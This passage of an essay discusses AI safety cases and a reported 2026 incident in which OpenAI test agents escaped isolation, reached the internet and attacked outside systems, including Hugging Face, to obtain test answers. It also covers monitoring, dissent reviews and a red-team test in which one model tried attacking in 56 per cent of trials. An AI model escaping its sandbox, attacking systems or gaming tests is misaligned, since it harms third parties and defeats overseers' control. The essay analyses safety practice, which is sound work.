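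Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is "acceptably safe to deploy in a given context". This definition includes both limits of the bounded standard: an acceptable level of risk and a stated setting. OpenAI would use safety cases at an earlier stage than deployment. It calls them "an aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

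The proposal asks developers to base their case on how they train the model to behave, how they isolate it, and how they monitor it. 卜 describes the procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. After a team writes its case, someone outside the team looks for flaws in it and writes a dissenting report, and the team must respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can stop the training run. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, training stops automatically. If someone discovers a problem that might invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company must be ready to pause every affected run.

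These last two rules come closest to Yudkowsky's self-pausing design because they let training continue only while the argument for its safety holds and people are paying attention. They wouldn't stop a run whose dangers appeared in neither the monitoring nor the dissenting report, and the reviewers all work for the company that wants the model. thezvi was unsure whether the proposal would be enough but thought it would be far better than existing practice if OpenAI carried it out in full. By November the company said it had introduced safety cases.

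### Two readings of the summer

Much in these events supports people who expect gradual improvement. The agents took some private data and caused a lot of repair work, but no one has reported any injuries. Both companies found the faults, disclosed them and changed their methods. Most of the failures were also ordinary. For example, OpenAI had a monitoring system that would probably have caught the agents, but had not switched it on for these tests.

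The corrections seem to have worked, at least on the fault OpenAI knew about. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the test the agents had been taking and planted opportunities to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack in 56 per cent of trials, and Astra in none. This is a small, real version of the omnipotence test, since it shows what a model does when an option that should be closed appears to be open. The absence of failures in a set of trials doesn't rule out rare ones.

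OpenAI had described this way of working a few weeks earlier in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). It reported unexpected failures in a model that some employees were using. The company had withdrawn the model, built new tests and protections, and then restored limited access. It concluded that releasing models step by step was valuable. OpenAI published the paper on 20 July, the day its investigators connected its own agents with the attack on Hugging Face.

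thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, draws the opposite conclusion from that report. If developers keep patching one problem after another, he writes, they are "sitting on a time bomb". The repairs in early July are a good example for his side. OpenAI closed off what the agents had been using, the agents were still looking for answers, and they soon found other ways to reach the internet. The non-adversarial principle would count that continued search as the real fault.

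Large numbers of agents make the problem worse. OpenAI found that its normal product setup could make a model more than a hundred times less likely to attack the systems around it. If this lowered each agent's chance of trying from 50 per cent to 0.5 per cent, there would still be a more than 99 per cent chance that at least one of 1,000 agents acting independently would try. In July, agents also shared what they discovered.

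The bug rule would have helped before anything went wrong, because it would have required engineers to fix an agent they expected to attack strangers' computers for a test answer if it ever got online, however confident they were that it couldn't. By late May, the bounded standard also called for action. It assumed that the agents had no internet access, and someone had seen that they did, so the tests should have stopped until the company had a new argument for their safety. As with the 737 MAX, a defender can blame the bounds rather than the standard, but the standard protects people only if those in charge find out that a bound has failed. Here they learned what the failure meant about two months too late.

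OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date, but the intended successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, was worse at the things the company had worked on since July. Testers caught this before release, so the process worked. Still, improvement in one model evidently doesn't guarantee improvement in the next, and the evidence has to be collected again for each new model.

OpenAI has moved towards Yudkowsky's view that alignment should be the first line of defence, with other measures as a fallback, but it can't fully act on that view. *Path to Astra* says that monitoring can't replace good alignment, and that OpenAI wants future models to behave so well that they never trigger the safeguards. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the break-in taught OpenAI not to rely on isolation alone. But it also says that OpenAI relies heavily on isolation and monitoring during training, when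 it can't yet be sure how a model will behave. OpenAI therefore trains its frontier models without live internet access, and has teams of its strongest models keep trying to get out of the isolated environment.
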